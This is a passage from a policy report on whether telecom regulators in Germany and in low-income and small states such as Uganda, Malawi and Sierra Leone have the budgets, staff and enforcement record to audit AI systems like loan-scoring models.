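| Facial recognition by police | Another of the five bodies | An independent chamber in the Bundesnetzagentur for federal police; state authorities for state police |

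In both countries, the telecom regulator would probably not audit the loan model. BaFin's list covers payment and e-money companies, the nearest German equivalents of a mobile-money subsidiary. Governments with several capable supervisors have assigned AI used in lending to the one that already oversees lenders.

The German government considered other arrangements in its draft law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Bundestag, 2026). It argued that a single authority for all AI would take too long to create, and that leaving supervision to the federal states would produce conflicting interpretations. It decided against having the federal data protection commissioner supervise AI systems used by police, border authorities and courts, partly because data protection authorities had no experience of regulating products. Officials also expected a shortage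 of AI specialists and did not want several authorities competing for them.

For those sensitive systems, the law instead created the independent chamber, made up of the Bundesnetzagentur's president and vice-presidents, who may not take instructions from anyone. The regulator has less independence when it oversees tax authorities. If it suspects that a federal tax authority's AI system breaks the Act, it can use its enforcement powers only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the two do not agree by the regulator's deadline, the case passes to the ministry.

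### What Germany expects it to cost

The German draft contains a detailed public estimate of what a telecom regulator needs for this work. Parliament's changes then raised that estimate, according to the budget committee report, *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses* (Schäfer, Hoppermann and colleagues, 2026).

| Bundesnetzagentur only | Draft, March 2026 | Revised, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist posts | 33.2 | 35.2 |
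| Support posts | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Staff, equipment and overheads per year | €6.2 million | €6.6 million |
| Other running costs per year | €6.3 million | €6.5 million |
| One-off costs | €3 million | €7 million |

The revised total is about €13.1 million a year, plus the one-off costs. About half of the yearly figure is for staff and their overheads, and the rest is mainly for IT systems, a sandbox and a link to the EU database. A country of one million people would also need a database link and a complaints desk, so its costs would not fall in proportion to its population.

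Officials built the estimate by working out how many minutes each task would take in a year, multiplying that time by the hourly pay of the staff involved, and adding other expenses. For market surveillance itself, they estimated 28,480 hours at an average of €59.69 an hour, or €1.7 million. They then added €4.1 million for running the IT system, AI training and networking.

The regulator's tasks in the draft add up to about 68,750 hours, or 43 posts at 1,600 hours a year each, which matches the draft's total. Market surveillance takes about 18 posts. Handling complaints and approving tests of high-risk systems in real conditions take nearly six each. Helping other authorities with difficult cases takes four, and imposing fines takes fewer than two.

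These figures are rough estimates. Federal authorities told the drafters that the work was hard to estimate because they had no comparable earlier task to go by. Most gave one total for the year because a figure for a typical case would have been falsely precise, so the estimate can't be used to work out how many AI systems those 18 people could examine in a year. Officials also assumed that the sandbox would offer only advice, without computing power or data, and planned to revise its costs after a first phase ending in 2030.

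The government did not expect the posts to supply all the expertise. The drafters wrote that in-house staff often have broad knowledge but lack specialised AI skills, so the regulator's competence centre would have to hire outside experts. They expected the centre to need fewer of them as the staff learned.

The Bundesnetzagentur's posts are also only part of the national cost. BaFin expected to spend about 31,300 hours a year on market surveillance of AI in finance, more than the Bundesnetzagentur planned for all its sectors. The federal cybersecurity office asked for 13 posts. The yearly cost across all levels of government is about €49 million, of which the federal states and municipalities pay two-thirds.

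The final law assigns the tasks but does not fund the posts, which depend on annual budgets. The government wants the ministries concerned to find the posts and money within their own budgets. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung* (2026), the digital committee recommended that parliament reject an opposition motion asking the government to fill the regulator's posts promptly when the law took effect.

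### Enforcement so far

None of the four telecom regulators appears to have published a fine or a corrective order under the AI Act by early December 2026. This is weak evidence about their ability, because the high-risk duties have not begun and Germany's regulator received its powers only on 29 July. Still, Europe has no record yet of a telecom regulator auditing an AI system.

The Bundesnetzagentur began with advice, opening an AI help desk for companies and public bodies in July 2025, a year before it had any power to enforce the Act. By late January 2026 the help desk's web pages had about 50,000 views, but the regulator had received only about 90 enquiries, according to the government's answer to a parliamentary question, *Zu den Aufsichts- und Kontrollmandaten der Bundesnetzagentur im Bereich der Digitalpolitik* (Bundestag, 2026). Of the 55 enquiries from companies or public authorities,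 16 were general questions about the Act and 11 were about staff training in AI.

The same answer describes a closer precedent. The Bundesnetzagentur also houses the body that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in Germany. That body received 884 reports through its complaints portal in 2024 and had not penalised any provider by February 2026. At the start of 2026, 34 of the Bundesnetzagentur's 3,033 full-time-equivalent staff worked on the Digital Services Act and the AI Act together. Its independent AI chamber must send parliament a first activity report by 31 March 2027, eight months before the high-risk duties begin.

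## Do regulators in low-income and small states have the staff and money?

Germany's telecom regulator expects AI supervision to require 45 posts and about €13.1 million a year. That is $15.1 million at an assumed $1.15 to the euro, almost exactly what the Uganda Communications Commission (UCC), the telecom regulator of a low-income state, planned to spend on all its staff in the year to June 2026. UCC could still afford an AI unit of three to five people. A regulator in a country of a few hundred thousand people might have to spend 30% to 50% of its income on a unit that size.

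The figures behind these comparisons cover income and pay for Uganda and fees for Malawi. Liberia's regulator describes its problems without giving figures. None of these sources includes a headcount or the number of engineers and data specialists employed, and none covers Sierra Leone, The Gambia, Rwanda, Eswatini, Vanuatu or Samoa. The small-state calculation therefore uses a hypothetical regulator.

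### Who pays for a regulator

Telecom regulators usually collect much of their income from the companies they license. An operator pays for its licence and the radio frequencies it uses, and often pays a levy on its revenue. Uganda's levy is 2% of gross revenue. MTN Uganda paid the Uganda Communications Commission (UCC) 42.5 billion shillings in May 2025 on its 2024 revenue (Mumbere, *MTN Pays shs42.5bn in Statutory Levy to UCC*, 2025). That is about $11.8 million at an assumed 3,600 shillings to the dollar, and about 17% of the revenue UCC had budgeted for that financial year.

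Some fees come in too irregularly to pay salaries. *Mobile Sector Taxation* (2025), a paper by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, lists a Ugandan licence transfer fee of 2.5% of the previous year's gross revenue or $50,000, whichever is higher. The Uganda Communications Commission receives nothing from this fee in a year without a transfer.

Spectrum charges are steadier but harder to raise. They have been a significant source of revenue for Malawi's government, according to TechAfrica News, but MACRA revised them because excessive charges could discourage investment and keep prices high. Raising them to pay for AI specialists would work against that policy.

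A regulator in a small market also has few companies to charge. The Liberia Telecommunications Authority's *Strategic Plan* (2026) lists "over-reliance on operational revenue from a limited number of licensees" among the regulator's weaknesses. If one large operator paid late, the regulator could have trouble paying its staff.

A foreign company that sells a loan-scoring model pays none of these charges, so phone operators, and ultimately their customers, would pay to supervise AI used by other industries. MACRA's proposed data protection fees would spread the cost by charging lenders and banks too, but would raise little from the largest companies. Malawi has about 10 million active mobile-money accounts, according to GSMA's *Driving digital transformation of the economy in Malawi*. If two companies held all of them and each paid the top fee of K7 million, the total would be K14 million,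 or about $8,100.

### What Uganda's regulator earns and keeps

UCC's budget is in Uganda's Ministry of ICT's *Ministerial Policy Statement* for 2025/26. These are proposed figures, so actual spending may differ.

| UCC, year to June 2026 | Billion shillings | $ million | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 262.7 | 73.0 | 100% |
| Staff pay | 54.9 | 15.2 | 21% |
| Other running costs | 60.8 | 16.9 | 23% |
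| Development projects | 73.4 | 20.4 | 28% |
| Paid to the government's Consolidated Fund | 60.6 | 16.8 | 23% |
| Paid to the ministry | 8.5 | 2.3 | 3% |
| Paid to a state ICT college | 4.6 | 1.3 | 2% |

UCC would pass on 28% of its revenue, mostly to the Consolidated Fund, the government's general account. Half of the 2% levy goes there by law (Uganda Mirror, 2026), and UCC wants that half returned to the communications sector. It also complains that state-owned operators owe it regulatory fees and that the government taxes its regulatory equipment.

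UCC would keep about $52.5 million, but much of that already has a purpose. The development budget pays for projects such as computer laboratories in schools and internet access in libraries. Staff pay and other running costs come to about $32 million.

UCC's income is also uneven. In the first half of 2024/25 it collected only 34% of the revenue budgeted for the year, and MTN's levy arrived in the eleventh month. Salaries are due every month, so UCC needs reserves or other steady income to cover the months when little revenue arrives.

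The 2025/26 plan would raise UCC's pay budget by 21%. This suggests UCC can get approval to spend more on staff, though the increase may cover higher salaries, new posts or both. The comparison with 2024/25 is inexact because that year's spending lines add up to 6.9 billion shillings more than the stated total.

The detailed workplan shows what UCC currently pays for:

- 11 billion shillings for consumer awareness
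- 7.5 billion for inspections of operators
- 6.4 billion for monitoring service quality
- 1.7 billion for seven research reports with universities

AI supervision does not have a line of its own.

### Why money does not always bring staff

UCC's pay is high by local standards. Even if the commission had 400 employees, its pay budget would average about $38,000 each, more than 30 times the World Bank's ceiling on income per person for a low-income state. That might attract plenty of good lawyers and radio engineers, but people who can test a loan model can also build one, so the regulator has to match what phone companies, banks or employers abroad would pay them.

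A public body often cannot raise a specialist's pay even when it has the money. Its pay scale may tie a data scientist's salary to that of an administrator of the same rank, so raising one salary may mean raising many. UCC's budget goes to parliament as part of the ministry's submission, so politicians who may already think a regulator's salaries are too high can question its pay plans. In Liberia, President Joseph Boakai wants to cap the pay of executives and board members at state-owned enterprises, according to allAfrica's *Liberia* in December 2025. It is unclear whether the cap would cover the telecom regulator. If it did, an experienced specialist might earn as much as the regulator's head, which few public bodies would allow.

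Liberia's regulator lists "stagnant staff compensation" and too little money for training among its weaknesses. Without training, the regulator has to recruit people who already have the skills and can ask for higher pay. If it does train people, it may then be unable to pay them enough to stay.

Inflation can have the same effect as a pay freeze. Prices in Malawi have risen quickly, so salaries fixed in kwacha lose value until they are raised. The GSMA wants telecom companies in Malawi to have better access to foreign currency. A regulator would probably face the same shortage when paying a foreign consultant or a cloud-computing company.

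Hiring approvals are another obstacle. Uganda's Auditor General counted 301,600 vacant public service posts at the end of 2024, 46% of the approved total, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). This is weak evidence about UCC, which has its own income. Halfway through 2024/25, UCC had spent 45% of its annual pay budget, possibly because a few posts were empty or just because some payments fell later in the year.

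A small unit is also vulnerable to staff departures. Suppose each specialist has a 20% chance of leaving in any year. A unit of three then has a 49% chance of losing at least one within a year. If it has only one data scientist, the chance of losing that person within three years is also 49%. By the time a corrected loan model is due for retesting, there may be nobody left on the staff who understands the first round of tests.

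Hiring a contractor avoids the pay scale but leaves the skills outside the regulator. From 2018, Liberia's regulator relied on Telecom International Alliance to monitor phone traffic, check operators' revenue declarations and combat fraud. President Boakai suspended the contract on 31 October 2025. By February 2026, the regulator and the tax authority had not explained who was doing the work, according to allAfrica's *Liberia*.

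The arrangement also made the money harder to follow. In an audit of how the government, the regulator and TIA shared telecom revenue, the auditors put the government's share at 546.1 million Liberian dollars, while management insisted it was 575.2 million. allAfrica reported that the auditors recommended regular checks of the amounts billed, collected and paid out. A regulator that hired an outside firm to test AI systems would need an employee who could check the firm's work, and the contract would have to leave the data and the test code with the regulator.

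### The cost of a unit of three to five people

A regulator in a low-income state would need only part of the German estimate if it started with one task, auditing loan models and similar systems that use personal data. The smallest workable unit would be a data scientist to run the tests, a lawyer to write the demands and orders, and an investigator to deal with companies and complainants. A unit of five would add a data engineer to get the records into usable form and a second data scientist.

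The assumed salaries are $50,000 a year for a data scientist, $40,000 for a lawyer or data engineer and $30,000 for an investigator. Employer costs, such as pensions, insurance and office space, add 30%. Training costs $5,000 a person. Outside experts charge $800 a day and work 40 days a year for the smaller unit and 60 for the larger.

| Yearly cost | Three people | Five people |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | $120,000 | $210,000 |
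| Employer costs | $36,000 | $63,000 |
| Computers and software | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Training | $15,000 | $25,000 |
| Outside experts | $32,000 | $48,000 |
| Total | $233,000 | $386,000 |

For UCC, the larger unit would cost about 1.4 billion shillings, which is less than it planned to spend on research with universities and about an eighth of its consumer awareness budget. Even if salaries had to double, the unit would cost about $659,000, or 1.3% of the income UCC keeps. A lack of money is therefore a poor explanation for why Uganda has no AI unit. Permission to pay market salaries, or a decision that the work is UCC's responsibility, would matter more.

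MACRA would find it harder to pay for the same three-person unit in Malawi if it had to rely on the proposed data protection fees. The highest fee is worth about $4,100, so 58 companies would have to pay it to cover the unit, before MACRA funded the rest of its data protection work. MACRA also has income from licences and spectrum, but it would have to divide that money between AI specialists and its existing duties.

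For the small-state comparison, assume a country with 200,000 phone customers who each spend $8 a month. Operators' revenue is $19.2 million a year. A 2% levy brings in $384,000, and if licence and spectrum fees bring in the same amount, the regulator's income is $768,000. Assume also that the regulator has 15 employees and passes nothing to the treasury.

| | UCC | Invented small-state regulator |
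|---|---|---|
| Income it keeps | $52.5 million | $768,000 |
| Germany's yearly AI estimate as a share of that | 29% | About 20 times the income |
| Unit of three as a share | 0.4% | 30% |
| Unit of five as a share | 0.7% | 50% |

The German estimate equals more than three-quarters of what the invented country's customers spend on their phones, and its 45 posts are three times the regulator's whole staff. Lower salaries would not solve the problem. If UCC filled 45 posts at an average salary of $40,000 plus employer costs, they would cost about $2.3 million instead of the $7.6 million in the German estimate. The other running costs, mostly for IT, would still be about $7.5 million at German prices, although UCC could leave out parts such as the EU database link.

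Small states differ widely in income, and this strongly affects whether their regulators can pay for a dedicated unit. If customers spent $30 a month instead of $8, the regulator would have $2.9 million a year. Even with salaries twice as high, a three-person unit would cost about $389,000, or 14% of the regulator's income. This is a heavy cost, but a government could decide to pay it. At $8 a month, the regulator would have to move staff off spectrum or consumer work, or ask the government for money.

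The smallest regulators might start with one data specialist and borrow legal help from the attorney general's office. The specialist could ask lenders for records and run simple tests. But the work would stop if the specialist took a holiday or resigned, and nobody else at the regulator could check the results before a company challenged them.

### What donors pay for

The World Bank renewed its support for MACRA in March 2026, with plans for technical assistance and capacity building in data protection, cybersecurity and the related laws (Onyeagoro, *Malawi Secures World Bank Backing to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Data Protection Frameworks*, 2026). The listed aims did not include AI audits, although better data protection staff would be useful for them.

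This kind of support is less suited to salaries than to an AI unit's other costs. In the three-person example, a donor could reasonably pay for the computers, training and outside experts, which come to $77,000 a year. The remaining $156,000, two-thirds of the total, is for salaries and employer costs. A donor could cover those for a few years too, but when the project ended the regulator would have to find the money or lose the staff.

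MACRA wants the data protection authority and the national computer emergency team, both now inside MACRA, to become independent institutions. An AI unit that relied on the data protection law would probably have to move with the data protection authority. The new institution would need its own managers, accountants and offices before it could hire more auditors, and registration fees might have to cover all these costs.

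### Whether AI tools could stretch a small staff

AI tools can already do part of an auditor's work. A language model can summarise a long technical document, point out where it contradicts a company's earlier answers, turn a badly formatted file into a clean table and write code to compare loan approvals for men and women. Cleaning up files may be the most useful of these for a regulator with no data engineer.

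The gain depends on how much of an audit consists of such work. Suppose a unit of three has 4,800 working hours a year, and training, complaints and administration take a third of them. That leaves 3,200 hours for audits, and each audit takes 300 hours:

| Task | Hours without AI tools | Hours with AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the system and demanding records | 40 | 40 |
| Reading documents and cleaning data | 80 | 20 |
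| Running tests | 60 | 15 |
| Hearing the company and writing reasons | 70 | 70 |
| Checking that the company obeys | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 300 | 195 |

The unit could then complete about 16 audits a year instead of 11. Even if the tools did all the reading and testing instantly, it could complete only 20. The hours behind these estimates are illustrative, and a regulator could test them cheaply by having a person and an AI tool check the same old file separately. The tools might also help staff draft demands and reasons faster. But companies have the same tools and can answer a short question with hundreds of pages of polished documentation.

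Regulators may find it easier to buy software than to create permanent posts. By January 2025, MACRA was setting up systems to monitor broadcasts, check operators' revenue and register phones, and it planned to buy a platform to analyse misinformation trends, according to Mlanjira in *MACRA to lead Data Privacy Week campaign* (2025). UCC's 2025/26 plan includes 7.5 billion shillings (about $2.1 million) for its technical monitoring systems, about nine times the yearly cost of the three-person unit.

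Software cannot make up for missing records or authority, and a person still has to reach the finding and defend it in court. The company's lawyers will ask how the software reached its result, and the regulator will need an employee who can repeat the test without the software.

Another difficulty is that the loan file contains the financial records of thousands of people, so sending it to an AI service abroad would be a transfer of personal data. MACRA could hardly question lenders about their foreign processors if it uploaded the same customers' records to one of its own. It could remove names and phone numbers first, but detailed payment histories can still identify people. Running a freely downloadable model on its own computers would be safer, but MACRA would need someone on staff who can install the model, keep it secure and notice when its answers are wrong.

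## How well have they supervised technology that others build and run?

Telecom regulators have long had to check networks, handsets and billing systems that better-informed companies build and run. They have done best with service quality, because they can measure dropped calls without seeing inside the network. It is unclear, though, whether their fines brought lasting improvement. They mostly check handsets by reviewing paperwork from foreign laboratories. They have done worst at monitoring operators' traffic and revenue, using systems that outside vendors supplied and lawsuits delayed.

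### Measuring dropped calls

A regulator can ask an operator for its network's counts of connected and dropped calls. These counts cover the whole network, but they come from the company under inspection. The alternative is a drive test, in which phones in a car make calls along a planned route while software records the results. It is independent of the operator but covers only the roads and hours the testers choose.

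Seychelles, a small state, had no separate regulator in Allen's 2003 survey. It now has the Seychelles Communications Regulatory Authority (SCRA), which hired a contractor, Metro Global Telecom Services, to test its two mobile networks in October 2024. The contractor drove more than 1,300 kilometres on the three main islands, in two rounds at least a week apart. Some phones made ten-second calls to see whether they connected, and others made two-minute calls to see whether they dropped. The drop rate is the number of dropped calls divided by the number that connected. SCRA's *Voice Quality of Service Report* (2025) gives these results:

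| | Limit | Airtel | Cable & Wireless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short calls that connected | At least 97% | 98.66% | 96.67% |
| Two-minute calls that connected | | 1,654 | 1,630 |
| Of those, calls that dropped | | 44 | 56 |
| Drop rate | At most 2% | 2.66% | 3.44% |

Both operators exceeded the 2% limit for dropped calls, but the evidence against Airtel is weaker. If Airtel's true rate had been exactly 2%, the testers would have expected 33 dropped calls and seen 44 or more by chance about 4% of the time. Results for single regions are even less reliable. In the west, Airtel dropped one of 99 calls in the first round and nine of 105 in the second. A regulator that fined Airtel over the west alone would be relying on ten dropped calls, so it needs an employee who can explain sampling error to a court, even if a contractor ran the drive tests.

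SCRA published the operators' responses in April 2026. SCRA's *Regulatory Summary of Feedback of Cable and Wireless (Seychelles) Ltd* (2026) reports that the company brought forward its network improvements and that its own before-and-after tests showed faster data and quicker connections. SCRA's *Regulatory Summary of Feedback of Airtel Seychelles Ltd on Mobile QoS Improvements* (2026) reports that Airtel had added capacity at 20 sites but left some coverage problems to its 2028–2029 investment plans. SCRA had found the fault independently, but neither summary mentions a fine or a second independent test, so it relied on the companies for evidence that they had fixed it.

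### When the operators' figures look good

MACRA's *First Quarter Quality of Service Report* (2025) relies entirely on data supplied by Malawi's operators. According to these figures, Airtel dropped about 0.35% of calls in early 2025 and TNM about 0.42%, both well below the 2% limit.

*Enhancing QoS/QoE in Malawi* (Chingancheke, 2025), a presentation by MACRA's quality assurance manager, describes customers complaining to the regulator about dropped calls and poor coverage while operators' quarterly reports met many of the main limits. The reports could still have been accurate. A customer with no signal cannot start a call, so there is no call to drop. A national average also hides bad districts, and a two-minute test call has more time to drop than a short everyday one.

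MACRA responded with a project in 2023 and 2024. With help from an ITU consultant, its staff and the operators ran drive tests together, processed the data in the same rooms and agreed on what to fix. They found weak coverage, high drop rates and slow internet. The operators fixed many of the faults and budgeted for the rest in 2025. MACRA and the operators also agreed on a stricter drop-rate limit of 1.5%, but the new rules were still with the justice ministry in July 2025.

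Connecting Africa's *Malawi, ITU launch mobile network quality project* called Malawi's approach lighter than in countries that fined operators. Joint testing makes the results harder to dispute, but the operators also know where and when the test will happen. Complaints about service quality continued in 2026, according to ITWeb Africa's *Malawi seeks new telecom competition*.

Other regulators do more of the measuring themselves. UCC assessed four networks in Ugandan towns in August and September 2024, at peak hours and in places such as commercial centres and health facilities, according to Broadcast Media Africa's *Regulator Evaluation Of Mobile Communication Services* (2025). In Sierra Leone, software copies performance files from each operator's network, checks that they are reliable and calculates eight measures, according to Sewah's *Roundtable on Telecommunication Service Quality*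 (2025). Another company, SALCAN Telecom, hosts the system for the regulator, the National Communications Authority (NatCA).

Sierra Leone's earlier rules gave NatCA no mandate to monitor 4G. NatCA's *The Communications Quality-of-Service Regulations, 2025* (2025) adds that mandate and requires operators to keep raw data for at least 12 months. NatCA may audit the data, run drive tests and hire a consultant each year to check its own results. Submitting false data is a breach. If an operator misses a target for two months in a row and does not correct the fault, NatCA can fine the operator and add 10% of the fine for each day the fault continues.

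### What the fines achieved

Sierra Leone was fining operators long before these rules. In August 2017 the regulator, then called NATCOM, fined three of them a total of $1.35 million and ordered them to give their customers free calls, according to ITWeb Africa's *Sierra Leone telcos sanctioned over QoS*. The largest fine, $750,000, went to Airtel, which was becoming Orange. In January 2025 the regulator fined Orange $1 million for repeatedly missing quality targets, as Jalloh (2025) reported in *Gross negligence and poor leadership*. The regulator gave Orange until the end of February to improve or face more penalties, according to Premier Media's *Orange Sierra Leone Fined $1M by NatCA for Poor Network Quality*.

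Rwanda's regulator, RURA, has a similar history with MTN. It fined the company $140,000 in 2009 and later fined it 3 million francs, then worth $4,788, for each day its service stayed below standard, according to The Standard's *Rwanda fines MTN, warns Tigo over service*. MTN called the later fine unfair. It cited a test by Ericsson, a network equipment maker, that found MTN's network within the limits, according to The EastAfrican's *MTN fined over low quality services*.

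KT Press reported that RURA gave MTN new deadlines in 2021. RURA fined the company again in July 2025 for two days of disruption, according to The New Times' *MTN Rwanda fined over network disruptions*. The fine was 30 million francs, about $21,000 at an assumed 1,440 francs to the dollar. TechAfrica News (2025) reported that MTN Rwanda has since said its service-quality dispute with RURA is closed.

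Chad, also a low-income state, got no better result from a much larger fine. Its regulator fined Airtel $8.8 million in 2023 for missing investment commitments. In a 2025 national audit, Airtel scored 98 out of 200 and its competitor Moov Africa scored 124, both below standard, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Regulators in Chad and Zambia Sound Alarm Over Poor Mobile Service Quality* (2025). The audit found faulty equipment, poor maintenance and energy supply problems.

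Service might have been worse without the fines, but at least one operator in each of the three countries was in trouble again later, partly because many faults come from the power supply. In Zambia, a larger country included for comparison, the number of cells that had failed quality limits for at least three months fell from 23,675 in early 2025 to 12,188 a year later. The regulator, ZICTA (2026), attributes the drop to operators' spending on backup power and fuel contracts. A fine can give an operator a reason to buy generators, but it also leaves less money for them.

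### Approving a handset

Type approval looks like the closest precedent for testing an AI system before release. In practice, regulators in low-income and small states seldom test the handset. The usual procedure is:

1. The manufacturer or importer applies, giving the model number and technical specifications.
2. The applicant attaches laboratory reports, usually from abroad, on the phone's radio power, frequencies, electrical safety and the radio energy a user's body absorbs.
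3. The regulator's staff check that the laboratory is accredited, that the reports cover this exact model and that the phone uses frequencies the country has set aside for phones.
4. The regulator issues a certificate, sometimes with a number that must appear on the product.
5. Inspectors may later look for uncertified models in shops.

A national laboratory for testing handsets would be expensive and would mostly repeat tests done elsewhere. Accepting foreign test reports is sensible because laboratories use similar standards and handsets of the same model behave much alike. Software updates seldom change a phone's radio signal, but retraining a loan model can change exactly what the laboratory tested. Few accredited laboratories test loan models, so a regulator would also have few reports to accept.

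Malawian law requires companies that provide encryption to register with MACRA and hand over their source code, according to CIPESA's *State of Internet Freedom in Malawi 2018* (2018). European regulators have a similar power to demand the source code of an AI system. MACRA would need specialists to make use of source code, and even they would learn little from a loan model's code about whether the model is fair, because its behaviour depends heavily on its training data.

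### Malawi's "spy machine"

Phone companies are taxed on the revenue they declare, so governments want an independent count of the traffic. They also want to catch fraud, such as international calls disguised as local ones to avoid fees. A monitoring system connects to the companies' equipment and collects call records, which can show who called whom. Some systems can also capture what people said.

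MACRA bought the system in the Kimu lawsuit, the Consolidated ICT Regulatory Management System (CIRMS), from the US company Agilis International for $6.8 million between April 2009 and September 2010. MACRA asked in its bid documents for the ability to intercept phone and internet communications, according to Bizcommunity's *Court stops 'spy machine'*. It argued in court that it wanted CIRMS to check service quality, revenue, fraud and the use of spectrum, which are ordinary regulatory tasks, but the system could do more than that.

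In September 2012 High Court judge Healy Potani ruled that MACRA had no power to install CIRMS, according to Bizcommunity's *'Spy machine' has great potential of abuse, says court*. The Supreme Court of Appeal later quashed a High Court judgment that had blocked the system. The Nation's *Macra Wins 'Spy' Machine Case* names two other citizens, Hophmally Makande and Eric Sabwera, as the challengers in that case.

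The operator TNM then sued, arguing that its customers feared for their privacy and might take legal action against it. It won a temporary injunction in May 2017 but lost the following month, according to ITWeb Africa's *Malawi to go ahead with controversial CIRMS* (2017). CIPESA notes that the government reportedly put CIRMS into use in January 2018, more than seven years after MACRA bought it.

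By then the 2016 Communications Act barred MACRA from monitoring content, but somebody still has to check what the software collects. That would mean auditing a complex system that a foreign company built and MACRA deploys.

### Ghana's contract and Liberia's unpaid fines

Ghana, a larger country included for comparison, paid vendors to run its monitoring. The tax authority backed one company, Subah Infosolutions, and the telecom regulator backed another, Afriwave, according to MyJoyOnline. The government dropped both because they worked from call records and could not monitor revenue in real time, according to 3News' *Court orders Communication Ministry to release US$89m KelniGVG contract in 7 days*.

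It then gave KelniGVG an $89 million build-operate-transfer contract, under which the company installed and managed the platform and would later hand it over to the state. The contract cost about $1.5 million a month, down from $2.6 million for Subah, according to Citi Newsroom (2018). At almost $18 million a year, it cost more than Germany's regulator expects to spend on AI supervision, and more than 40 times the estimate for a five-person AI unit. Critics, including the think tank IMANI Africa, called the contract wasteful because the earlier vendors already provided the service, MyJoyOnline reported. The communications minister defended it.

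The contract led to several court rulings:

- Subah sued over the loss of its contract and won an order stopping the regulator from making new contracts with third parties. The Court of Appeal refused to delay that order, Citi Newsroom reported, and KelniGVG could not work while it applied.
- Citizens asked a court to halt the contract because the platform would connect to the operators' networks and expose private data. The judge refused, according to GhanaWeb's *Court dismisses injunction motion against Kelni GVG contract*.
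- A court gave the communications ministry seven days to release the contract, 3News reported.
- In a case about EI 63, an emergency order from 2020, a judge told Vodafone, MTN and GVG to stop collecting data under the order and to destroy what they had. Vodafone, GVG and the regulator each had to pay the man who sued about $3,300, according to Commsrisk.

These rulings dealt with contracts, privacy and disclosure. None settled whether the platform counted revenue correctly, which was the reason for buying it.

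In Liberia, a low-income state, the regulator could not get revenue data from two operators, Lonestar MTN and Orange. In June 2024 it fined them $300,000 each, partly for refusing to submit the data, and neither had paid nearly two months later (allAfrica, 2024). The regulator had a contractor to check revenue declarations at the time, but the contractor could not make the operators cooperate.

### Which steps the regulators did themselves

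The table sets these three tasks against the seven steps needed to oversee a loan model.

| Step | Service quality | Type approval | Traffic and revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Learn that the system exists | Yes, every network has a licence | Only if the importer applies or an inspector finds the phone | Yes |
| 2. Have the power to demand information | Yes | Yes, as a condition of approval | Yes, but Malawi's courts took years to settle how far it went |
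| 3. Obtain the records | Yes, mostly from operators | Yes, from the applicant | Through a vendor's system; Liberia's operators refused |
| 4. Test | Uganda itself; Malawi with the operators; Seychelles through a contractor | Rarely; foreign laboratories do it | Mostly vendors |
| 5. Reach findings | Yes, against a fixed limit | Yes, by comparing reports with standards | Only with the vendor's figures |
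| 6. Issue an order | Yes | Yes, by refusing a certificate | Yes, but Liberia's fines went unpaid |
| 7. Check that the company obeys | In part; Seychelles relied on operators' reports | In part, through shop inspections | Yes, while the system works |

Regulators most often needed outside help with testing, which is also the part of an AI audit that requires the scarcest skills. Hiring a contractor can still be reasonable. SCRA's contractor published its method, call counts and formula, so anyone can check the arithmetic. Regulators could ask the same of a firm that tests loan models, although that firm would also need access to customers' financial records, which a drive test does not require.

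### Where the parallel with AI fails

Regulators can run a drive test without access to the operator's software, and they can test some AI systems in the same way. A regulator could ask a chatbot a few hundred health questions from local phones, in local languages, and repeat them a week later. It could count the answers that contradict the national guidelines on treating malaria. In Malawi, MACRA has no clear power to act on the results, but it would need little more than a few phones and a medical adviser to run the test and publish them.

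A loan model is harder to test from outside than a phone network. The regulator cannot easily create a test customer with a year of mobile-money history, so it depends on the lender's records. Testing can also take much longer, because an auditor may wait months to learn whether a borrower repaid, whereas a drive tester knows within two minutes whether a call has dropped.

The larger difference is in how performance is measured. Sierra Leone ties most of its service limits to ITU standards. At a workshop there in July 2025, regulators and companies agreed that putting those standards into national rules makes enforcement easier, according to ITU (2025). The measures are still imperfect, as the complaints in Malawi and MTN's dispute in Rwanda show. On 2 December 2026, Rwanda's regulator submitted a proposal to ITU on linking the events that network engineers monitor to the resulting service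 quality. But everyone accepts that a lower rate of dropped calls is better and that a network that drops no calls passes.

Loan scoring has no equivalent. Suppose 6,000 men and 4,000 women apply, and a perfect model identifies the 70% of men and 50% of women who would repay. If the lender approves exactly those 4,200 men and 2,000 women, every reliable borrower gets a loan, but men's approval rate is 20 percentage points higher. To make the same number of loans with equal approval rates, the lender would have to approve 62% of each group, refusing 480 men who would have repaid and lending to 480 women who would not.

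Either result could be called fair, depending on whether fairness means treating reliable borrowers alike or giving both groups the same chance of a loan. A regulator could adopt a rule of thumb that US agencies have used for hiring since 1978. It treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. In this example, the women's rate is 71% of the men's, so even a model that made no mistakes would fail this test. The regulator would then have to decide whether the gap in repayment reflects something lenders may consider, such as income, or past unfairness that they should not repeat.

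Regulators have been cautious even with easier questions. ITU reports that participants at the 2025 workshop thought it premature to enforce quality rules on internet apps such as calling services, and wanted test results used only for information. Sierra Leone, which hosted the workshop, went further the same month by setting quality limits for licensed apps.

Mobile money is the closest these regulators have come to supervising something like the loan model. Sierra Leone requires the service to be accessible at least 99% of the time, transfers to arrive within ten seconds, and staff to resolve failed transactions within a day, according to Sewah. These limits cover whether the service works and how fast, so a lender could meet them all and still unfairly refuse a woman a loan. Staff from the Ugandan and Sierra Leonean regulators are also helping to edit an ITU text on measuring the quality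 of mobile money services.

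## Did creating separate telecom regulators improve the sector?

Phone services usually improved after governments created separate regulators, but they were improving almost everywhere, and economists disagree about how much of the gain the regulators caused. The most consistent finding is that selling a state phone monopoly produced better results where a separate regulator existed. The evidence that competition between operators improved services is stronger than the evidence for regulation. Most of the studies measure only what the law said about the regulator, so they cannot show whether an agency with good engineers did better than one with no staff.

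### Selling the monopoly

*An Empirical Analysis of Competition, Privatization, and Regulation* (Wallsten, 1999) covers 30 African and Latin American countries from 1984 to 1997, including Malawi, Mozambique and Uganda, which are low-income today, and Mauritius, a small state. Wallsten counted a regulator as separate if it was not directly under a ministry's control, and a phone company as privatised from the year the government sold any part of it. Wallsten measured competition by the number of mobile operators that the old monopoly did not own.

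Wallsten used regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while holding others constant. For fixed phone lines, the calculation was roughly:

lines per 100 people = a × mobile competitors + b × privatised + c × regulator + d × (privatised and regulator) + other factors

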